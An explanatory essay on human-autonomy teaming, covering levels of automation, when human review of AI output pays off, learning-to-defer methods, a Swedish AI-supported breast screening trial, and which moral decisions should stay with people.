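# Human-autonomy teaming: delegating decisions to AI and keeping ethical oversight of them

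## What human-autonomy teaming is

In human-autonomy teaming, people and at least one AI system with some self-direction work interdependently towards a common goal. The phrase came into regular use in the late 2010s, mainly among researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The idea is older. A 1991 NASA report described a crew member or flight controller and an "intelligent system" as a team whose members actively cooperate. Most early experiments simulated military missions, but hospitals and offices now have such teams too.

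In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system analyses a chest X-ray and reports a probable collapsed lung, which the radiologist cannot see. Clicking "accept" makes the system file the report and book an urgent follow-up, while clicking "reject" leaves the radiologist to write the report alone. The hospital has delegated the first reading to the system, meaning that it has given the system the task and some authority over how to do it. The radiologist is the overseer, responsible for checking the system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Rejecting the finding would be an override. If the system had passed the X-ray on without a suggestion, because doctors tend to judge X-rays of that kind better, that would have been deferral. The system counts as an AI agent because it has tools to file reports and book follow-ups, whereas a program that only displayed a probability would not.

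A competent person and a competent machine do not make a good team without further work, even when the machine only advises. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an MIT study of radiologists using a diagnostic tool called CheXpert. The tool performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet by the magazine's account their diagnoses became less accurate when they used it.

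### Autonomy and automation

A much-cited definition of the human-autonomy team comes from Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 empirical studies that researchers usually cite under the name of Thomas O'Neill, first author of the journal version. O'Neill and colleagues require the members to work interdependently towards a common goal, so that each one's work depends on the other's. The machine must fill a distinct role that a person would otherwise have to take. It must also have what their co-author McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, calls "a significant degree of agency", meaning some latitude to propose or choose a course of action. Finally, the people must recognise the machine as a member of the team.

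The word "autonomy" marks a contrast with automation. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in a review also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe automation as technology that does a narrow, well-defined job as its designers programmed it to. An autonomous system can make decisions independently of human control, adapt to situations its designers did not plan for, and direct its own actions towards a goal. In their example, a fighter pilot sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which a self-directing drone replaced the trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does and has to take the drone's support on trust. Lyons and colleagues concede that the boundary lies partly "in the eye of the human beholder", since both machines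 run on algorithms.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI in US military teams, uses "autonomy" differently, to mean a state that a person or a machine can be in. Describing that state requires specifying whom they are autonomous from and what they are autonomous to do. A spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects a fault has high autonomy to protect itself, even though engineers programmed the response in advance. A person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that act. This second usage is more practical for anyone deciding what to delegate, because it describes autonomy for a particular task rather than for a whole product. For example, the radiology system may analyse any film that arrives but may not file a report.

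### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have long described that freedom with a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The levels are listed below in the form that later became standard, with the X-ray case alongside.

| Level | What the machine does | With the X-ray |
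|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist reads the film unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every condition that could fit |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows the likeliest three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Names a collapsed lung |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Files the report after a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Files after ten minutes unless the radiologist stops it |
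| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Files and notifies the radiologist |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Files; the radiologist can look the report up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Files, and sends notice of the cases it selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | Files; the radiologist has no part in it |

O'Neill and colleagues class systems up to level 4 as automation, those at levels 5 and 6 as partially autonomous, and those at level 7 or above as highly autonomous. Only systems at level 5 or above count as team members, so the hypothetical radiology system just qualifies, while an advisory tool that only displays its findings does not. In practice the difference looks small, since the two systems differ only in who sends the report once the doctor has agreed.

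The reviewers excluded a study of how anaesthetists and nurses make critical decisions about a patient's airway because it dealt with decision support. All 76 studies they included were simulations, 57 of them of military or emergency work, and none took place in a working organisation. Most of what researchers know about doctors and machine advice therefore comes from the related and much older field of human-automation interaction.

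A single number for the level of automation also hides differences between the parts of a task. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

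The radiology system scores high on gathering, because it fetches the new image and the patient's earlier films from the archive without a request. It also scores high on analysis, since it measures, compares and calculates a probability without help. It scores in the middle on decision, where it makes one suggestion that the doctor may refuse, and it waits for approval before acting. A hospital infusion pump has nearly the opposite profile. A doctor chooses the drug and the rate, and the pump delivers the dose for hours by itself.

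Breaking the task up in this way reveals delegations that a hospital might not notice it had made. Suppose the same system also sorts the day's films by urgency. No radiologist approves the order of the queue, so both decision and action are highly automated for that task, and a patient whom the system wrongly ranks last waits longest. The stages also affect one another. A radiologist who formally keeps the decision still sees a film on which software has already circled the suspicious region. This is one way automation bias can arise, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without giving enough weight to contrary evidence.

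### Supervisory control, and being in or on the loop

Sheridan's underwater vehicles were an early case of supervisory control. Industrial researchers had used the term in 1934 for the division of work between people in a production team. In the engineering sense described in the National Academies report, a person decides on the goals, handles the high-level tasks, monitors whether the system is running normally, diagnoses problems and intervenes. In the typical design, one computer sits beside the operator and summarises, predicts and advises. A second computer travels with the robot and runs its sensors and arms. An operator can then supervise many robots from one command station, which is much of the design's appeal, but they must divide their attention among all of them.

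Supervisory control covers two different jobs. A person in the loop must approve each decision before the system acts. This is level 5, the level at which the radiologist works. A border officer does the same job when a face-recognition system compares a traveller with a passport photograph and recommends "match" or "mismatch" for the officer to approve or veto. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, but the system does not wait for approval. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects beforehand. At level 7, the person learns of the action only after the system has taken it, and may be able to do no more than limit the damage. At higher levels, the person may never learn of the action.

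A hospital can move from one arrangement to the other with only a small change in its software, and the radiologist's screen might look much the same afterward. If the system began filing every film it classed as normal, and the radiologist could still call up and correct any of them, the radiologist would go from in the loop to on the loop for most of the day's patients.

"Human in the loop" can be confusing because it has a second meaning. In machine learning, it often refers to people who correct or label a model's outputs to improve the model, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) uses it this way. A product can have humans in the loop in this sense and still act on patients or customers without anyone's approval. Even requiring a person's approval does not guarantee much by itself. A radiologist who has four seconds per film before clicking to approve is in the loop, but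 may not have meaningful human control, which is control that responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands what the system does.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about the machine's role in human-autonomy teaming. Tong traces this disagreement to two computing pioneers. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider wrote of thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed augmenting human intellect with a system of artefacts, methods and training that stayed under the person's control.

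The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known of those who later took Engelbart's side. He objects to the assumption, which a ten-step scale encourages, that more automation always means less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and asks designers to aim for high levels of both. A modern digital camera, for example, handles light metering and image stabilisation automatically and leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. The National Academies committee partly agrees with him, saying that people have misread the levels as implying a conflict between human and machine control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

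Shneiderman therefore concludes that designers should stop calling machines teammates and instead call them "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances". These names make clear that the machine serves the person's goals and that the person stays responsible. He argues that "teammate" misleads users because it implies abilities that designers may be unable to deliver. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, makes the point more bluntly in *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM. He says that people have to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas with an AI system only the answers matter.

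The camera example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because a photographer sees at once whether the picture is right. The radiologist may not learn for days whether the lung had collapsed, and so cannot have the same control over the result, however good the interface is.

The National Academies committee granted that Shneiderman's objections had merit but kept the word "team". It reasoned that nobody calls a soldier and his or her rifle, helmet and map a team because the equipment has no interdependent part in the task, whereas some non-human partners do. Soldiers, police, trained dogs and drones all took part in the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. The dogs had a real function, though nobody needed them to search as a human would. Team members in this sense need not have equal ability, responsibility or authority, and the committee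 reports general agreement in the field that a person should be in charge.

On this view, the metaphor serves as a specification. Studies of successful military crews show what team members have to do for one another, such as backing each other up and taking on extra tasks when needed, and engineers can try to build systems that do the same. NASA researchers have drawn up three such requirements: two-way communication about goals and reasons, openness about what the automation is doing and why, and an interface that lets the operator reassign tasks as conditions change. The committee admitted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, and it expected the need for coordination to grow as the systems became more capable.

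The two camps agree on who should be in command. They disagree about how the word affects the people who hear it, which researchers can test. The dispute was still going in 2025, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*

### What the label changes

In some settings, labelling a teammate as an AI has very little effect on cooperation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports on games in which players chose how much to contribute to a group, and some had a teammate labelled as an AI. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not, although players with an AI-labelled teammate reported slightly less pressure to conform. In a survey, those players described the AI as trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but also saw it more as a tool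 than as a teammate. People evidently hold both views at once, which is a problem for a definition that depends on whether they recognise the machine as a team member. A wider review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, also finds that people tend to regard AI as a subordinate.

*Cracking the Case Together* (2026), a study of people solving a mystery with an AI system, gives more support to the view of AI as a teammate. Participants who saw the AI as a teammate or colleague felt more cohesion, and their conversations were more collaborative and cheerful. This is only a correlation, though, and pleasant conversations could just as easily have led participants to see the AI as a teammate.

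The important question for oversight is whether the label affects checking. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom worked in organisations that listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Everyone received the same documents, but some managers read that an AI tool had produced them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

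Calling the AI an employee rather than a tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main measures across the whole sample. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts. In that group, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work caught 16% fewer errors (7 percentage points) than those who thought it came from an AI tool, and they were 44% more likely to ask for an additional review. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. Emma Wiles suggested an explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who make an error in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made the error.

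The finding rests on few people. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports 813 reliable responses. If each came from a different manager and the 23% share held among them, about 60 managers in the affected group saw each label. Organisations with AI agents on their charts also tend to be larger, and more of them are in technology and finance, so some other feature of these firms may explain why the label matters there. Most readers saw the finding in the published summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. That summary cites an 18% drop in errors found, from a study of more than 1,200 managers, and doesn't mention the subgroup.

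This gives Shneiderman's side some support, since the word may weaken checking once an organisation has made the role official. It doesn't refute the committee's argument, because designers can build for coordination without giving the software a name and a job title.

*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, suggests that studies are better sorted by how the AI is connected to the work and who keeps control and responsibility than by the word "teammate". When an AI system privately advises one person who still makes the decision, the relevant topics are reliance and override. When its output goes to a whole group, they are coordination and the willingness to speak up, and when it assigns tasks to workers, they are delegation, handoffs and workload. The radiologist with the doubtful X-ray is a case of private advice, even if the hospital calls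 the software a teammate.

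## Deciding how much to delegate

A hospital has to decide which of an AI system's findings a radiologist should check before it works out how to check them. Checking takes time, and the radiologist may change a right answer to a wrong one as well as correct mistakes. A simple calculation shows when review is worthwhile, and much of the technical work on passing cases from machines to people applies the same calculation to each case.

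### When human review pays

Suppose a system decides cases alone and gets a share p of them wrong. If each uncaught error causes a loss of L, the average loss per case is p·L. A reviewer who looks at every case and catches a share d of the errors reduces that loss to p·(1−d)·L, so review prevents an average loss of p·d·L per case.

Review also has costs. The system was right in a share 1−p of cases, and the reviewer wrongly overrides a share f of those right answers, losing M each time. On average this costs (1−p)·f·M per case. The reviewer's time costs a further c for every case, whether the system was right or wrong. Review therefore pays when

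p·d·L > (1−p)·f·M + c

In an invented example, a hospital replaces its X-ray system with a newer one that makes a quarter as many errors. Its radiologists catch a smaller share of the new system's errors, partly because people check less carefully when a machine is usually right. An uncaught error costs £10,000, and overriding a correct answer costs £1,000. Radiologists override 3% of correct answers, and each review costs £20 in staff time.

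| Per case | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Saving from caught errors | £120.00 | £10.00 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | £29.40 | £29.85 |
| Cost of the radiologist's time | £20.00 | £20.00 |
| Net effect of review | gain of £70.60 | loss of £39.85 |

With the newer system, wrong overrides alone cost about three times what the radiologists save, so review would do more harm than good even if they were unpaid. They would have to catch 99.7% of the errors to break even. The fall in the error rate or the fall in the catch rate would have been enough on its own to make review cost more than it saves. Review costs close to £50 per case throughout, but it would save only £30 if just the error rate had fallen and £40 if just the catch rate had fallen.

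Dropping the review does not make patients worse off in this example. The older system with review loses £129.40 per case, of which £80 comes from missed errors and £49.40 from the review. The newer system without review loses £50 per case.

The hardest quantities to measure are d and f. A hospital's records show how often radiologists overrode the system, but not how often they should have. A hospital can find out by planting known errors among the cases, as Wiles and colleagues did with documents in their study of managers.

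### What averages hide

L is an average, so an estimate of it can be badly wrong when a few cases do most of the harm. Suppose that one in a hundred of the newer system's errors costs £10 million instead of £10,000. The average error then costs about £110,000. If radiologists catch the catastrophic errors as often as the others, review saves about £110 per case, more than its cost of about £50. But a catastrophic error occurs only once in 20,000 cases, so a trial of 5,000 cases would have a nearly 80% chance of containing none. A hospital that estimated L from such a trial would stop the review.

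Some organisations may also reasonably pay for review that costs more than it saves on average. A £10 million loss might force a small clinic to close, whereas a large insurer can spread such a loss over many hospitals.

Adding up cases one by one also ignores that many may fail together. A hospital that reads 10,000 films a month with the newer system should expect about 50 errors, which staff can manage if they are spread over the month. But if a software update makes the system misread every film from one scanner, all 50 might fall on the same afternoon, and each would do more harm because the staff could not deal with them all at once. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, that relying on a small number of underlying models makes failures more correlated and can cause them to cascade.

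Correlated errors can also make review more valuable, because a radiologist who spots a shared fault early can prevent later errors. A random 5% sample would include at least one of the 50 misread films about 92% of the time, so radiologists don't have to check every film. However, radiologists who catch only a fifth of the errors they see would notice the fault about 40% of the time, so the sample needs careful readers.

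### Deferral

Checking every film or none is a crude policy when some are much harder than others. If the system can estimate how likely it is to be wrong on each film, the hospital can send only the doubtful ones to a radiologist.

C. K. Chow studied this problem from the 1950s for machines that recognise printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine may reject a case instead of answering, for a fixed penalty. If the penalty for rejecting a case is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through this example for a yes-or-no question. The machine answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. The decision depends only on where the probability falls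 relative to these thresholds, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a "yes".

The estimates must be accurate near the threshold. A system that reports 95% when its true accuracy is 75% will keep cases it should hand over. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

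Chow's rule also takes no account of who receives the rejected case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, filled this gap. If every error costs the same and asking is free, the system should defer when the person's probability of being right on that case is at least as high as the machine's:

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | case)

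Suppose the system has a 90% chance of reading a wrist film correctly, while radiologists get 95% of such films right. On a chest film with a faint shadow, the system has a 70% chance and radiologists get 60% right. Mozannar and Sontag's condition sends the wrist film to the radiologist and leaves the chest film with the system. Chow's rule, with the 80% threshold, does the opposite. The radiologist may also know things the system does not, such as how the patient looked in the consulting room, which favours deferring to them.

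When asking a person takes time or money, the person has to be enough better than the AI to justify it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the equivalent condition for numerical predictions, which is that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

Such a system can fail if its builders train the machine on all the cases, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which the cases fall into two groups and the person classifies the larger group perfectly. The model can only separate the classes with a straight line. If it trains on all the cases, it finds a line that suits neither group, but it can find one that works well for the smaller group if it leaves the larger one to the person.

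Their method therefore trains prediction and deferral together, so that the model can specialise in cases where the person is weak. It adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training penalises the model for giving a low score to the correct answer and, whenever the person got the case right, for giving a low score to "defer".

This requires a record of the person's decisions on many cases with known answers, and the person's behaviour has to stay much the same afterwards. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or availability. It also warns that error rates may differ between groups of people and that accountability may be unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

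Reviewers' availability matters because deferred cases can queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) count the extra waiting caused by deferring a case as part of the cost of deferral. Their system defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the total cost of deferral, so the threshold rises as the backlog grows. A doubtful answer that would go to an expert when the queue is short might go straight to the customer when it is long. In the X-ray example, reviewing the older system's output costs more than it saves once a backlog pushes c from £20 to above £90.60.

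Saketos and colleagues also deal with missing evidence. A hospital finds out whether the system was right only when a person reviews the case. If the system does well by chance on its first few reviewed cases, it may stop deferring similar ones, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the overestimate of its accuracy. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy, so it defers more while evidence is scarce. But they assume that the experts are always right, which amounts to setting d to 1 and f to 0.

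### How people handle deferred cases

Designers often test deferral by combining a machine's answers with answers that people gave when working alone. This assumes that people treat a deferred case like any other, but two experiments show that they do not.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers estimated that a system that deferred 1% of images to people would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3 at most. The system had deferred every photograph that participants saw, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the system's own answer was wrong for half of them.

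People were right 58.4% of the time when they were told nothing about the system's output, and 61.9% when a message told them it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more. Showing the system's prediction lowered accuracy, because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped them. People and the system also tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on about 66% of the images the system had classified correctly, but only about 50% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred ones.

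In medicine, a similar message had a worse effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, and each condition had its own treatment. Some clinicians saw all the predictions of an AI system. For others, the system hid the predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

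On these difficult judgements, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Their accuracy was 50% when they saw the wrong predictions and 55% when the system deferred. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the kind of error changed. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time when working alone and 42% of the time when the system deferred, about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions.

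The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the conditions with a visible score. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

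One difference between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. In the Serengeti study, people received a whole decision, while the clinicians received only part of one and could still see the system's predictions for the other conditions. Leaving every decision about a patient to the clinician might avoid the problem, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test this. Their test also favored deferral, because they used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a working hospital system would have to estimate which ones to hide without knowing the diagnoses.

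### Which tasks suit delegation

Deferral divides the cases within a task between the AI and a person, but an organisation also has to choose which tasks to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features to consider, including complexity, duration and how much sensitive background information the task requires. Four of these most directly affect how much checking a person should do.

Criticality (L in the review rule) is the severity of the consequences if the task goes badly. It does not by itself determine how much to delegate, because a critical task may still be easy to check.

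Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check the result, so it affects both d and c. Programmers can run automated tests on a piece of code, whereas judging a piece of open-ended research may take an expert days. Tomašev and colleagues propose that nobody should delegate a task until there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If there is none, the delegator should divide the task into smaller parts until each can be checked. For example, a doctor might let an AI agent list the medicines in a discharge letter, because a pharmacist can compare the list with the prescriptions, but personally write the paragraph about the patient's prospects. Some judgements cannot be checked in parts. Whether a frail patient can cope at home depends on all the facts together, so checking each fact separately does not show that the conclusion is right.

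Catching an error late helps only if the action can be undone. A person can correct a draft email, but cannot undo a sent one, a completed financial trade or the deletion of a database that has no backup. An organisation can therefore let the system carry out reversible tasks and have someone check them afterwards, but someone has to approve irreversible ones beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same distinction to failed tasks, saying that the system may automatically reassign a task if its effects are reversible, but should stop at once or call a person if the effects are irreversible and the stakes are high.

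Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference. If a manager asks an agent for "a compelling logo", the error rate p has no clear meaning until the manager has seen some attempts and explained what is wrong with them. The manager therefore has to stay involved to specify the goal as well as to catch mistakes. Moral decisions are a separate issue, because an organisation may decide to keep some of them with people even where the calculation favours delegating them.

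Delegating a task also takes work, because someone has to specify it, choose who does it and check the result. For a short, predictable task with little at stake, that can be more effort than the task is worth. Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping the formal process for such tasks, which fall below what they call a "complexity floor". Their framework is a proposal, and they report no experiments showing that organisations that follow it delegate better.

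### How many agents one person can oversee

Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to the number of AI agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They give no general figure. The right number depends on the goal, the field, how reliable the agents and the overseer are, and how much the organisation will pay for accuracy.

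The time each check takes limits how many agents one person can oversee. An overseer who works for eight hours and needs four minutes per check can make at most 120 checks a day. If each agent makes 30 decisions a day and all of them need checking, that person can oversee at most four agents. If only one decision in ten needs checking, the limit rises to 40.

The real span is likely to be smaller, because the calculation leaves no time for breaks or difficult cases and assumes that the last check of the day is as good as the first. Tomašev and colleagues point out that reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between tasks both make errors harder to detect. Frequent requests for approval can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings because they see so many. An organisation that widens the span therefore tends to lower d as well as c, and may pay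 for review that catches very little.

### Changing the level as conditions change

In adaptive automation, the level of automation changes during the work. The system might take over more of the task when the person is overloaded, or require approval when the risk increases. Tomašev and colleagues recommend the risk-based version for permissions. An agent doing routine, reversible work could have standing permission to use its tools. An agent working in health care or critical infrastructure would get access only for the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a person approved it.

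Workload can favour delegating more when risk favours delegating less. After a serious motorway accident, a radiologist may face forty urgent films at once. The workload is a reason to let the system file more reports alone, but the danger to patients is a reason to check more of them. Both c and L in the review rule have risen. A hospital should decide in advance which films can wait, because a radiologist will have little time to decide during the emergency.

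People's reliability also changes over an ordinary day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to about 72% in the late morning. Most deferral systems would have kept sending them the same kinds of case. Mou and colleagues built one that learns how a person's accuracy varies over time, tracks whether recent answers were right, and gives the machine more cases when the person is doing badly.

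They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. It raised the combined score from 0.792 to about 0.836, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although they had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs, and accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The smallest gain could be due to chance.

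In the photograph task with simulated labellers, most of the improvement came from the learned pattern over time. Removing all feedback about recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Where fatigue is this predictable, a hospital might get much of the benefit from a rota that accounts for it. Feedback became more useful when a labeller departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives it only on the cases it defers. If it rarely defers to a tired radiologist, it may not detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that giving the machine more cases reduces human oversight just when the machine might be wrong.

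A comparison of accuracy leaves out the difficulty of handing control back to a person. Someone who has not been following the work has to find out what is happening before deciding what to do. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this gets worse as agents take over routine work, because people then step in only for unusual cases and critical failures, without the awareness of the situation they would have gained from doing the routine part. If a person needs twenty seconds to understand a problem and the system gives ten seconds' warning, d is close to zero however skilled the person is.

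Even with enough time, a switch is worthwhile only if it lasts. Suppose having a radiologist start reviewing the older X-ray system's films mid-shift costs £600 in delay and lost time. Review gains £70.60 per film, so the radiologist has to review at least nine films to recover the cost. Frequent switching could lose money even if each change looked right at the time. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar concern about tasks that pass back and forth between barely qualified agents, and suggest a waiting period before a task can move again. If the system can enter a stable state by itself, as a spacecraft does in safe mode, people have time to catch up before they take over.

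### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial tested letting software decide how much human attention each mammogram received. European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI.

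In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical (2024), examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas. They still made every diagnosis, so diagnosis was much less automated than the allocation of readers.

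An early analysis checked the arrangement's safety in the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without. False positives, in which a recalled woman turned out not to have cancer, made up 1.5% of examinations in both groups. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* later reported 29% more cancers detected, no increase in false positives, and 44% less reading work for radiologists. If every examination would otherwise have been read twice, a 44% saving means that nearly nine in ten were read only once.

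Gommers and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether using fewer readers would let more cancers through, so they counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That is the 12% reduction described in news reports, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was not more than 20% worse with AI, and the result met that standard.

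Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, so the higher sensitivity does not show how many of the additional cancers would have harmed the women. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

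The results fit the review rule well, since a second reader adds little on films where cancer is unlikely but costs as much as on other films. However, the trial compared two groups and tested the whole arrangement at once, so it cannot separate the effects of its parts. The marks and scores may have helped the radiologists find more cancers, while the new allocation of readers may have saved the time. The trial also cannot show what would happen if the software cleared the lowest-risk films without a radiologist.

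## Which decisions are moral, and who should make them

The Swedish trial used a cut-off in the risk score to decide which cases got a second radiologist. Choosing the cut-off is partly a moral decision, a choice that sets people's legitimate interests or rights against one another, so that facts alone do not settle it. A study can show how many cancers each cut-off would miss, but not how many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for giving radiologists more time with other patients. By contrast, whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung is a factual question, even though a patient's life may depend on the answer.

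In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) define moral decisions more broadly, as any that affect human values, including privacy and safety. By that definition, nearly everything a hospital's software does would count, because any misread scan can harm someone. In practice, they look for the narrower set of decisions in which one value has to give way to another. For example, a robot that searches a house for terrorists sacrifices the residents' privacy for other people's safety.

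### The moral choice inside a threshold

Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. Software predicts that Anna has a 90% chance of surviving with the bed and 50% without it, while Ben's chances are 40% and 10%. Giving Anna the bed leads to 1.0 survivors on average, and giving it to Ben leads to 0.9. Doctors who accept these predictions can still disagree about who should get the bed. A doctor who wants to save as many people as possible chooses Anna, one who thinks the sickest patient has the first claim chooses Ben, and one who thinks both deserve an equal chance tosses a coin.

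Now suppose the hospital sets the software to admit only patients whose predicted survival with a bed is at least 50%. This rules Ben out before any doctor has compared him with Anna, and would do so even if the bed were empty. Yet it looks like a technical setting, and an engineer might adjust it to stop the unit from filling up.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) wrote a more elaborate rule for a simulation of pandemic triage, which sorts patients by the care they will get. Their software gives a patient 1 point for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. It then adds or subtracts up to 1 point for priority, based on the patient's age, fitness, sex, marital status and profession, partly according to the user's own values. Patients with 3 points or more go to intensive care, those with at least 2 but fewer than 3 go to an ordinary ward, and the rest go home.

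Suppose two severely ill patients differ only in that one is married with children at home, and the user favours such patients. Marital status raises the married patient's score by 0.2 and lowers the single patient's by 0.2. If nothing else changes the scores, the married patient gets 3.2 points and an intensive-care bed, while the single patient gets 2.8 and a bed on the ward. Someone who checked only the threshold of 3 would not discover that marital status had determined who got intensive care.

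### The argument for keeping moral decisions with people

Van Diggelen and colleagues study military teams of soldiers and robots, and they give the person in such a team the role of moral agent. That person makes every moral decision and the machine makes none. They regard this as a condition of meaningful human control. The case for it, which researchers also make in medicine, comes down to four claims:

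1. Making a moral decision properly requires a grasp of moral reasons.
2. It also requires someone who can answer for the decision afterwards.
3. Present AI systems lack one or both of these.
4. People have both, if they also have enough time and information.

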